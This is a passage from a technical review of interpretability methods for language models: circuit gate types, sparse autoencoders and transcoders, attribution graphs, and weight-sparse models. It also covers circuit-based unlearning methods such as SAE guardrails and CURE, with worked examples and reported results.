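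Denoising starts with the heads off and switches one on. The OR output rises to 1, while the AND output stays at 0. The ADDER output changes under both noising and denoising. Searching in both directions therefore sorts the edges by gate type. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates.

The paper checks these labels by removing one or two edges into the same component, on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. In AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one edge from an OR gate had little effect, and in ADDER gates the second removal added substantially to the damage. The labels came from searches that handle edges one at a time, yet they correctly predicted the effects of removing pairs. Removing a circuit found in both directions also damaged the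 behaviour more than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising alone, which matters for unlearning. The two circuits were about equally faithful, so a faithfulness score would not have revealed this difference.

The gates partly match Wang and colleagues' classes of heads. AND gates usually join heads of different classes. For example, a name mover needs input from both S-inhibition and induction heads. OR gates almost always join heads of the same class, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. The three name movers form an ADDER gate at the output. This partial match gives the classes some independent support, since the gate search did not use them.

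The labels are less reliable than the truth table suggests, because real effects vary in size and each search needs a cutoff. If noising keeps many more edges than denoising, some ADDER edges will be mislabeled as AND edges. The paper assumes that the two searches should keep equal numbers of edges, and its misalignment scores were acceptable when they did. The mix of gates also depends on the search method. ACDC found roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while mask learning found far more ADDER edges, so one search isn't enough to determine how much of a model consists of backups.

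The type of gate can also depend on which components the analysis includes. Erramilli studied small transformers compiled from programs, two of which detect an "A" followed by a "B". If the analysis includes the internal variable that records "AB found", the output depends on it additively. If the analysis of the same networks includes only the current and previous tokens, an additive model explains about half the variation, and the rest requires an interaction term between them. The three gates also leave out suppression, as when a negative name mover counteracts a name mover.

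### Which tasks need a component

The third way of grouping compares circuits for different tasks. Merullo and colleagues studied GPT-2 Medium on two tasks that look unrelated, the indirect-object task and naming the colour of an object in a short list, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. The tasks shared the heads that detect repetition and the heads that copy the answer, but used different heads to select what to copy. Three inhibition heads and a negative head ruled out the wrong name in the indirect-object task, while three "content gatherer" heads passed on which object the question was about in the colour task. When the researchers blocked the model's attention from its last position to the question's key words, accuracy on the colour task fell to 35%, close to chance for three colours. Blocking this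 attention in three random heads instead left accuracy at about 50%.

Two circuits can use the same head for different purposes, so Merullo and colleagues tried to predict the effect of an intervention. GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right, and its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative head to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. The higher score is not surprising, because the intervention used knowledge of the right answer. The copying heads, which the researchers had not altered, provide better evidence. They gave less weight to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from their role in the indirect-object circuit.

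Reuse of components across tasks is far from universal. Merullo and colleagues note that the circuit for choosing a later year has essentially no overlap with the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) finds partial reuse between symbolic and ordinary-language versions of a task, but both versions ended in a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads may handle only the answer. Low overlap is also hard to interpret, because Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different edges could implement the same mechanism.

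When the circuits for two behaviours overlap heavily, unlearning one by removing the copying heads they share would probably damage the other. CURE addresses this problem by sorting components into forget-only, retain-only and shared groups. CLUE, by Chen and colleagues, uses AND and OR gates for a similar purpose. An OR gate could help because a task may not need a particular branch if another one does the same job.

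### Finding groups from the effects of removal

Comparing circuits requires a separate search for each task. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, look directly for the few heads whose removal harms one capability. They switch off a different random set of heads in each test and record the model's accuracy:

$$y = \beta_0 + \Phi x + \varepsilon$$

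Each entry of $y$ is the accuracy in one test, $\beta_0$ is the normal accuracy, $\Phi$ records which heads were off, and $x$ holds the unknown effect of each head. If accuracy drops whenever a certain head is off, regardless of which others are off, the regression attributes the drop to that head. A penalty pushes most effects to zero, so 100 tests can cover the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B. Finding five heads by removing one at a time, with a new search for each, takes 5,120 tests.

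Zeroing the five heads found for mathematics lowered Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by 40.6 points, and its average on four general tests by 1.0. It also lowered the model's score on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points, so the effect was not specific to one dataset. Zeroing the heads found for code lowered the code score by only 11.7 points in Llama, but by 49.0 in Qwen 2.5 3B. The grouping predicts the effect of removal almost by definition. The new finding is that the effect carries over to other tests of the same skill and largely spares unrelated ones.

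It is less certain which heads belong to the group. With 100 tests, only a third of the five heads matched those found by removing every head individually. Two heads accounted for most of the damage, and an earlier study of arithmetic had found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. The other three were included partly to allow for noise. Bair and colleagues found that keeping only the selected heads gave poor results, so the group is necessary for mathematics but is not a complete circuit.

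The regression treats interactions between heads as noise, which would be a serious omission in the indirect-object circuit but may be acceptable elsewhere. When Erramilli measured how components in Qwen 2.5 7B affect refusals, an additive model explained 98% of the variation in new tests, and adding pairwise interactions did not detectably improve it.

Bair and colleagues set aside "universal" heads, which many tasks depend on. Removing one such head from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its scores by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in code and 38 on the general tests. The model repeated sentences and answered every question in one coding test with the same function. If a search for mathematics heads had tested only mathematics, it could easily have selected this one.

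Bair and colleagues found that in Llama 3.2 models with one and three billion parameters, the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions in WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, depended on the same one or two attention heads. Removing one of these heads lowered both WMDP and MMLU scores to about 25%, the score for guessing, but left the average on three other tests largely intact. They suggest that the heads handle the multiple-choice format that WMDP and MMLU share. A model that has only lost the ability to answer in this format could therefore appear, from its WMDP score alone, to have unlearned hazardous knowledge. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they found no such head, and no group of heads whose removal greatly lowered the WMDP score.

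AI agents can now also propose groups and labels, but the indirect-object circuit has become a poor test of this ability because an agent that produces the published grouping may have memorized it during training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5, when asked about the circuit, describes its head classes and identifies individual heads by number.

### Heads with several roles

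Grouping heads is hardest when one head has several functions. In Pythia 1B, Xu found a head that attended strongly to the first token and also attended to the previous token, the current token and other nearby tokens. Many heads in these models put much of their attention on the first token whatever the text is about, so a search for a more specific pattern can select heads for which that pattern is only a minor function.

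Xu looked for attention heads in Pythia that retrieve where a person lives, using prompts that named two people and their cities and then asked about one of them. Removing the five heads that seemed to look up the city raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, and removing any one of them alone also raised it. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token. Xu then excluded heads of this type and selected five others. Removing those lowered accuracy by 16.2 points, so the second group did support the task.

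The same correction failed in OLMo 1B, where 78% of all heads are of the first-token type. All five selected heads belonged to it, but three supported the task, one interfered with it and one made almost no difference. Xu excluded the whole type, which is defined by a head's main attention pattern, and so discarded the three heads that supported the task. Removing the five replacement heads then changed accuracy by less than a point.

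## Circuits built from learned features and what they explain

An attention head with several unrelated functions is hard to describe, and an MLP layer with thousands of neurons is harder still. Single neurons are smaller but often no easier to describe, because they are typically polysemantic, meaning that they respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. Some researchers build circuits from features instead. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that is active on few inputs and often matches something people recognise, such as the past tense or the state of Texas.

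### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns features from a model's activations. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write its result as

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how active that feature is, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. The error $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ is whatever the features fail to reproduce. Suppose $\mathbf{b}$ is zero, $\mathbf{x}$ is (3.2, 3.9), and the only active feature has direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 5. The feature accounts for (3, 4), which leaves an error of (0.2, −0.1).

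Training an autoencoder reduces its reconstruction error while penalising active features. Marks and colleagues gave each autoencoder 64 times as many features as its input vector had dimensions, though only a few are active at once. In Pythia-70M, the reconstruction errors still made up 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

A transcoder has a similar structure but imitates a computation. It reads the input $\mathbf{x}$ of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output:

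$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{in}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{in}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{out}}$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the others to zero. Because a transcoder can replace the MLP layer, researchers can trace how earlier features produce later ones without going through the layer's polysemantic neurons.

Nobody knows the true features of an ordinary language model, so it is hard to tell whether autoencoders and transcoders find them. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a five-layer language model of children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active at a time. Most of these neurons have a clear meaning, and the researchers treated them as the true features. They then trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer and compared each neuron's output direction with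 the closest direction each method had learned. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.465 for the autoencoder and 0.709 for the transcoder. The transcoder's reconstruction error was only about 1%, so a method can reproduce a layer's output almost perfectly and still divide it into partly wrong units.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues treat each feature, and each autoencoder's error, as a node in the computational graph. They score the nodes by noising. For example, they patch values from "The teachers" into a run on "The teacher" and measure how this changes the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". Like EAP-IG, the method estimates these effects by averaging gradients, here over ten points. They score the edges between features similarly, then keep the nodes and edges whose scores exceed chosen thresholds. These estimates can be wrong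 for the reasons Zhang and Wang found in attention heads. The autoencoder's on-off function adds another source of error, whose size they did not determine.

Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject-verb agreement, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Part of this advantage comes from the error nodes, since each is a whole vector and can carry much more information than a neuron. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

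In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues conclude instead that circuits built from MLP neurons are as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. The disagreement may come partly from different definitions of "neuron". Marks and colleagues count any coordinate of the model's activations as a neuron, including those of the residual stream, while Arora and colleagues' finding concerns only MLP neurons.

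A circuit small enough for people to interpret may explain only a small part of the model's behaviour. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like …", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained, so that people could label them all. The labels describe a sensible procedure in which some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others carry this information past the end of the relative clause, and later ones promote the matching verb form. But the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, which means it accounts for about a fifth of the model's performance on the task.

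### SHIFT: removing features that a person judges irrelevant

The same study tested whether readable features help people edit a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

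Their method, SHIFT, first finds the feature circuit behind the classifier's decisions. A person then inspects each feature, using text that activates it and the words it promotes, and removes those that should not matter for the task. The circuit had 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, such as features that promote language associated with women. The table shows how often the classifier's answers matched the person's profession and gender on the balanced test, and its accuracy on the worst of the four groups (in per cent):

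| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

A gender score of 50% means the answers no longer depend on gender. SHIFT came close to this score without using any biographies that separated gender from profession. It also did at least as well as selecting 55 features automatically with labels from such biographies. Marks and colleagues could not try SHIFT with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

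This is good evidence that people can sometimes predict what an edit will remove by reading a circuit. However, it comes from one two-way classification task in a very small model. Removing a random 55 of the 67 features would show how much the researchers' judgement contributed, but none of the comparisons did this. The further training on the same biased biographies did not restore the dependence on gender.

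### How attribution graphs trace one output

Attribution graphs apply a similar idea to a single output on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed them at Anthropic using a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can write to all later MLP outputs:

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

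Here $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ holds the feature activations, and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. Replacing all the MLP layers with this transcoder gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, in a test limited to prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.

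To study one prompt, they add error nodes that supply whatever the transcoder missed, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original run. The output then matches the original exactly, but only because the error nodes fill the gaps. Freezing also makes the input to each feature a simple sum:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

Each term is the activation of an earlier node $s$ multiplied by its weight to feature $t$, and becomes an edge in the graph. In an invented example, a feature that promotes "Austin" receives input from three nodes. A "Texas" feature contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2, a feature that promotes capitals contributes 3 × 1 = 3, and an error node contributes 1. The total is 6, and the sixth that comes from the error node is unexplained.

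The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output, including indirect influence through other nodes. The pruned graph typically has about a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the model's behaviour. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so researchers group features with related roles into "supernodes" by hand. The simplified graph is a hypothesis, which they test by changing those features in the original model.

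### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model completes one of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

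In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin".

The researchers settled the labels and groups before testing them. To test each group, they inhibited it by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for naming a capital made it answer with words that were not capitals.

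To test the Texas step more directly, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and recorded which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce that answer, so this is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state. Changes in the model's output are better evidence than changes in other features, because the intervention method guarantees some of the internal effects in advance.

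Lindsey and colleagues chose to publish the Dallas example and their other cases because the method had worked on them. They report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

### What an attribution graph supports

An attribution graph can support an explanation of one output on one prompt if interventions in the original model confirm the steps, but some of the computation stays unexplained. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. In a representative graph from the 18-layer model, only 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens, and the rest came from error nodes. When a request for malware was disguised with odd spelling and capitals, nearly every node on the disguised words was an error node,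 so the graph could not show why the model refused.

Because attention patterns are frozen, the graph also doesn't show why the model attends to particular words. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why attention went to that word, which is the part that induction heads explain. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model chose B because certain features marked B as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. WMDP and MMLU questions are also multiple-choice, so a graph of a WMDP answer could miss the knowledge that someone wants to remove.

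*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention patterns to these graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses a single run of the model, without a transcoder, to trace why heads attend where they do.

A graph for one prompt may not apply to another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. The transcoder had divided "promote the word during" into narrower features for different contexts, and larger transcoders divided it further. An edit based on the features in a few graphs could therefore leave the same behaviour intact in other contexts.

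The replacement model may also reach the right output by a different mechanism than the original model. Cross-layer transcoders are prone to this. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows, in a small logical model with a known mechanism, that these transcoders can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps. A graph could then show a direct link from Dallas to Austin even if the model always goes through Texas. The Sacramento test supports the Texas step in the real model, but the direct link is less certain.

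Anthropic published software for making these graphs on open-weight models in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), so other researchers can check the method on models they can inspect and alter. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath discuss replications by several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

### Training a model to have readable circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI to be easier to interpret, rather than translating a finished model into features. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

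The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance with the rest of the model mean-ablated. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with a similar training loss.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

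In another circuit, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text to decide whether a list is inside another list. If this account is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting the whole model's behavior on new inputs is stronger evidence of understanding than a faithfulness score.

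Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models, though easier to read, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. They consider the method infeasible for frontier models. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes it as difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. Researchers could use a sparse model this way to explain how a dense one does a narrow task, but Gao and colleagues tested the method on only two simple tasks.

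Small, readable circuits can misrepresent the model. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) reproduces the main results but finds that the same pruning method also performs well on a nonsense task, for which the model should have no real circuit. Pruning also changed the roles of some nodes and could remove important attention patterns. The nonsense-task result resembles the problem Conmy and colleagues found with learned gates, which could partly fit behaviour that a network had never learned.

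Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without first choosing a task. They remove one weight at a time, find the text where its absence changes the model's predictions, and have a language model write a rule describing that text. To test the rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies and check whether this recovers the lost performance on new text. About 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Weights in the sparse models are therefore easier to describe, but most still lack a short description that works. A rule that passes describes when a weight matters but doesn't explain what it computes.

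An approach that takes less compute starts from an existing model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones, $W \approx AB$. Each unit between $A$ and $B$ reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, and researchers can ablate it like any other component. The method matched the accuracy of transcoders with less than 1% of their training data, and its circuits generally had fewer connections. They tested it on models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, but replaced only one matrix there. They replaced all attention and MLP matrices only in GPT-2 small, and had to fine-tune the result.

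### Blocking features while the model runs

Features can also be used to stop a model from using certain knowledge without changing its weights. An earlier method clamped features linked to the forget set, forcing them to a fixed value whenever they became active, but this also harmed unrelated answers. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dynamic SAE Guardrails, which first checks whether the whole input seems to concern the forbidden subject.

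The method selects features that are much more active on the forget set than on the retain set. For an input $x$ with $T$ tokens, it then computes

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{number of tokens on which a selected feature is active}}{T}$$

If $\rho(x)$ exceeds a threshold, the method clamps every selected feature to a large negative value at every token. Otherwise it changes nothing. The threshold is the 95th percentile of $\rho$ on the retain set of ordinary texts, so about 5% of those texts also trigger the clamp. If the threshold is 0.1, a 20-token question with selected features active on six tokens triggers the clamp because $\rho = 6/20 = 0.3$.

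Muhamed and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2b-it, a model with about two billion parameters. To exclude lucky guesses, they used only the 522 WMDP biology questions that the original model answered correctly in every order of the four options. Accuracy fell from 100% to 29.6%, close to chance. RMU, which changes the model's weights, lowered it to 50.0%, and the earlier clamping method lowered it to 59.2%. Each result comes from the settings that gave the lowest WMDP score while keeping at least 99% of the original MMLU accuracy.

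That MMLU score covers only 305 questions on history, computer science, geography and human ageing. It leaves out college biology, as well as virology, where RMU had caused large losses in earlier tests. A feature that is active on hazardous biology may also be active on ordinary biology, so the high score does not show that the method preserves related knowledge.

The method also selects features by how active they are, without measuring their effect on the output. Muhamed and colleagues prove that a feature's squared activation is proportional to its causal influence, but only if each unit of activation changes the output in the same way in every context. The features may be readable, but the method does not trace how they lead to an answer, so it produces a list of features instead of a circuit.

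Clamping needs no gradient calculations, and a developer can reverse it by removing the clamp. But by Deeb and Roger's standard it removes no information, because the weights are unchanged. Muhamed and colleagues report that clamping resists relearning attacks better than weight-based methods do, but someone who has the weights can run the model without the autoencoder and recover its original answers. Clamping can therefore restrict what users get from a model that a company runs on its own servers, but it cannot remove knowledge from a model with public weights.

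## Unlearning with separate rules for forget-only, retain-only and shared components

Unlike feature clamping, CURE changes the model's weights and uses circuits to decide how to change each component. Chen, Amiri and colleagues published the method in April 2026 for language models used as recommenders, which predict from a user's history whether they will like a new item. The aim is to delete some users' histories without making other users' recommendations worse.

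CURE's developers object to updating every weight with the same weighted loss, because forgetting and retention can then conflict.

### When one step harms forgetting or retention

Let $g_F$ and $g_R$ be the gradients of the forget loss and the retain loss. One step on the weighted loss, with learning rate $\alpha$, changes the weights by $-\alpha(\omega_F g_F + \omega_R g_R)$. For a small step, each loss changes by its own gradient multiplied by this change:

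$$\Delta L_F \approx -\alpha\big(\omega_F\|g_F\|^2 + \omega_R\, g_F\cdot g_R\big), \qquad \Delta L_R \approx -\alpha\big(\omega_R\|g_R\|^2 + \omega_F\, g_F\cdot g_R\big)$$

The squared terms always lower the loss. The product $g_F\cdot g_R$ is negative when the angle $\psi$ between the gradients is more than 90°, which is the definition of a gradient conflict. The step makes retention worse when

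$$\cos\psi < -\frac{\omega_R\|g_R\|}{\omega_F\|g_F\|}$$

and makes forgetting worse when $\cos\psi$ is below minus the inverse of that ratio. Since a cosine is never below −1, a small step can harm only the loss whose weighted gradient is shorter. If the two weighted gradients are equally long, it harms neither.

Suppose the retain gradient is $g_R = (1, 0)$, the forget gradient is $g_F = (-2, 2)$, and both weights are 0.5. The cosine between the gradients is −0.71, which is below −0.35, the threshold for harming retention. The update subtracts $\alpha(-0.5, 1)$ from the parameters, which lowers the forget loss by $3\alpha$ and raises the retain loss by $0.5\alpha$.

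Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* that conflicting gradients do no harm by themselves. Averaging them still lowers the total loss if the step is small enough. They expect problems when the conflicting gradients also differ greatly in size and the loss curves sharply. A step then helps the task with the larger gradient less, and harms the other task more, than their gradients predict.

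The gradients for forgetting and retention often seem to conflict in unlearning. In *BLUR*, Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025) used negative preference optimisation with a retain loss to make Llama-2 7B forget news articles, and the cosine between the two gradients was negative for most of training. With a fixed weight on the retain loss, the update kept switching between favouring forgetting and favouring retention.

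*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that when the gradients of the forget and retain losses conflict strongly along a single direction in a weight matrix, any sufficiently small update along that direction that improves one loss worsens the other. An unlearning method therefore has to update the weights in other directions or find components that matter for only one of the two losses.

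### From a viewing history to a circuit

CURE largely follows the experimental set-up of *Towards Efficient and Effective Unlearning of Large Language Models for Recommendation* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), whose method, E2URec, is one of CURE's main competitors. Each prompt lists the films a user has watched and asks whether the user will like another one. The model answers "Yes" or "No", and a user rating above 3 counts as "Yes".

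The circuit search measures the gap between the two answers, $\Delta(x) = p(\text{Yes}|x) - p(\text{No}|x)$. It scores each edge by edge attribution patching, with this gap as the metric. CURE builds the corrupted prompt by replacing one item in the history:

1. Use gradients to find the three items in the history that most influence the answer.
2. Build a graph that links every user to the items they have interacted with, and score the items by personalised PageRank. This score measures how often a random walk that keeps returning to the user visits each item. Keep the 50 highest.
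3. For each influential item, take the ten lowest-scoring of those 50 as possible replacements.
4. Run the model on the resulting prompts, at most 30, and choose one.

The replacement is therefore something the user could plausibly have watched, but not one of the closest matches to their taste. The full version is called CURE-AT, and a coarser variant, CURE-AI, omits these tailored prompts.

CURE turns edge scores into a circuit using the greedy search from Hanna and colleagues, which works back from the logits. Doing this separately for examples in the forget set and the retain set gives a forget circuit $C_F$ and a retain circuit $C_R$.

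### Three groups and three updates

CURE sorts the components by comparing the two circuits:

| Group | Membership | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Forget-only | In $C_F$ but not $C_R$ | $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\, g_F$ |
| Retain-only | In $C_R$ but not $C_F$ | $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\, g_R$ |
| Shared | In both | $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha(\omega_R\,\tilde g_R + \omega_F\,\tilde g_F)$ |

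All the neurons in a module go into the same group, so an MLP layer is forget-only, retain-only or shared as a whole. Components in neither circuit stay as they are.

The forget loss rewards differences from the original model's predictions on forgotten examples, measured by KL divergence. The retain loss penalises such differences on retained examples. CURE picks retained examples that lie close to the forgotten ones in the user-item graph, typically six for each forgotten example. Forgetting 20% of the training data, as in the experiments, leaves only four retained examples for each forgotten one, so CURE must have reused some or picked fewer than six.

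In the shared group, $\tilde g_R$ and $\tilde g_F$ are the original gradients unless the two conflict. If they do, CURE applies the projection rule from Yu and colleagues, which removes from each gradient the part that works against the other:

$$\tilde g_R = g_R - \frac{g_R\cdot g_F}{\|g_F\|^2}\,g_F, \qquad \tilde g_F = g_F - \frac{g_F\cdot g_R}{\|g_R\|^2}\,g_R$$

With the vectors from before, $g_R\cdot g_F = -2$, so

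$$\tilde g_R = (1,0) + \tfrac{2}{8}(-2,2) = (0.5,\,0.5), \qquad \tilde g_F = (-2,2) + 2\,(1,0) = (0,\,2)$$

With equal weights the step follows $(0.25, 1.25)$ instead of $(-0.5, 1)$:

| Step | Change in retain loss | Change in forget loss | Change in weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $+0.5\alpha$ | $-3\alpha$ | $-1.25\alpha$ |
| Projected | $-0.25\alpha$ | $-2\alpha$ | $-1.125\alpha$ |

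Retention now improves, but forgetting slows by a third. If the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, both projections would be zero and the component would not change. The rule can therefore fail to remove information from components where forgetting and retention conflict most.

Researchers disagree about whether forgetting or retention should take priority. Reisizadeh and colleagues keep the whole forget gradient and use only the part of the retain gradient perpendicular to it, because a deletion required by law has to succeed. They found that putting retention first worked less well on their data. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, put retention first and report good results. *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining* (2025) steers training towards weights where the forget and retain gradients agree, rather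 than modifying the gradients when they conflict, and tests this on image classifiers. Like CURE, CLUE, by Chen and colleagues, avoids uniform updates, but it separates the components by treating circuits as logical formulas.

### Results on films and books

Chen, Amiri and colleagues tested CURE with GPT-2 Large and Llama-2 7B on film ratings from MovieLens-1M and book ratings from GoodReads. For Llama-2 they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. They measured how well the unlearned model predicts ratings and how far its predictions on the forgotten data diverge from those of a model retrained without that data. AUC is the chance that the model scores an item the user liked higher than one they did not.

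| Data and model | AUC (%) | Accuracy (%) | Divergence | CURE-AT time (s) | E2URec time (s) | Retraining time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, GPT-2 | 76.9 | 69.3 | 1.93 | 1,700 | 3,200 | 29,300 |
| MovieLens, Llama-2 | 79.1 | 72.8 | 1.61 | 11,300 | 21,800 | 132,300 |
| GoodReads, GPT-2 | 72.9 | 70.6 | 0.98 | 600 | 1,900 | 15,800 |
| GoodReads, Llama-2 | 75.3 | 72.6 | 0.91 | 4,100 | 13,600 | 128,000 |

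CURE-AT had the lowest divergence in each setting. On GoodReads with GPT-2, retraining gave an AUC of 74.2% and an accuracy of 70.9%. CURE-AT's AUC was 1.3 points lower than that, and its accuracy was only slightly lower. ROME and WISE, two methods for editing facts in a model, were about as fast as CURE-AT, but their divergence in that setting was above 3.7. Gradient projection without circuits beat several of the other methods but did worse than CURE on both counts.

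The headline 3.5-fold speed-up over E2URec matches only the result for the coarser CURE-AI on GoodReads with Llama-2, where it took 3,900 seconds. CURE-AT, which gave the best predictions, was 3.2 to 3.3 times as fast as E2URec on GoodReads and 1.9 times as fast on MovieLens. The speed-up over retraining was between 12-fold and 31-fold. These times cover "the unlearning process", but it is unclear whether that includes the circuit search.

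The divergence figures are probably percentages. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average. It cannot exceed 1, or about 0.69 when computed with natural logarithms, so a value of 1.93 is impossible on the normal scale. Wang, Yang and colleagues label their figures as percentages, and E2URec scored a similar 1.91 on MovieLens and 0.90 on GoodReads with a smaller model, T5-base.

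On that reading, 1.93 means 0.0193, which is a larger difference than it sounds. Two models would differ by about that much if, on every forgotten example, one gave "Yes" a probability of 60% and the other gave it 40%.

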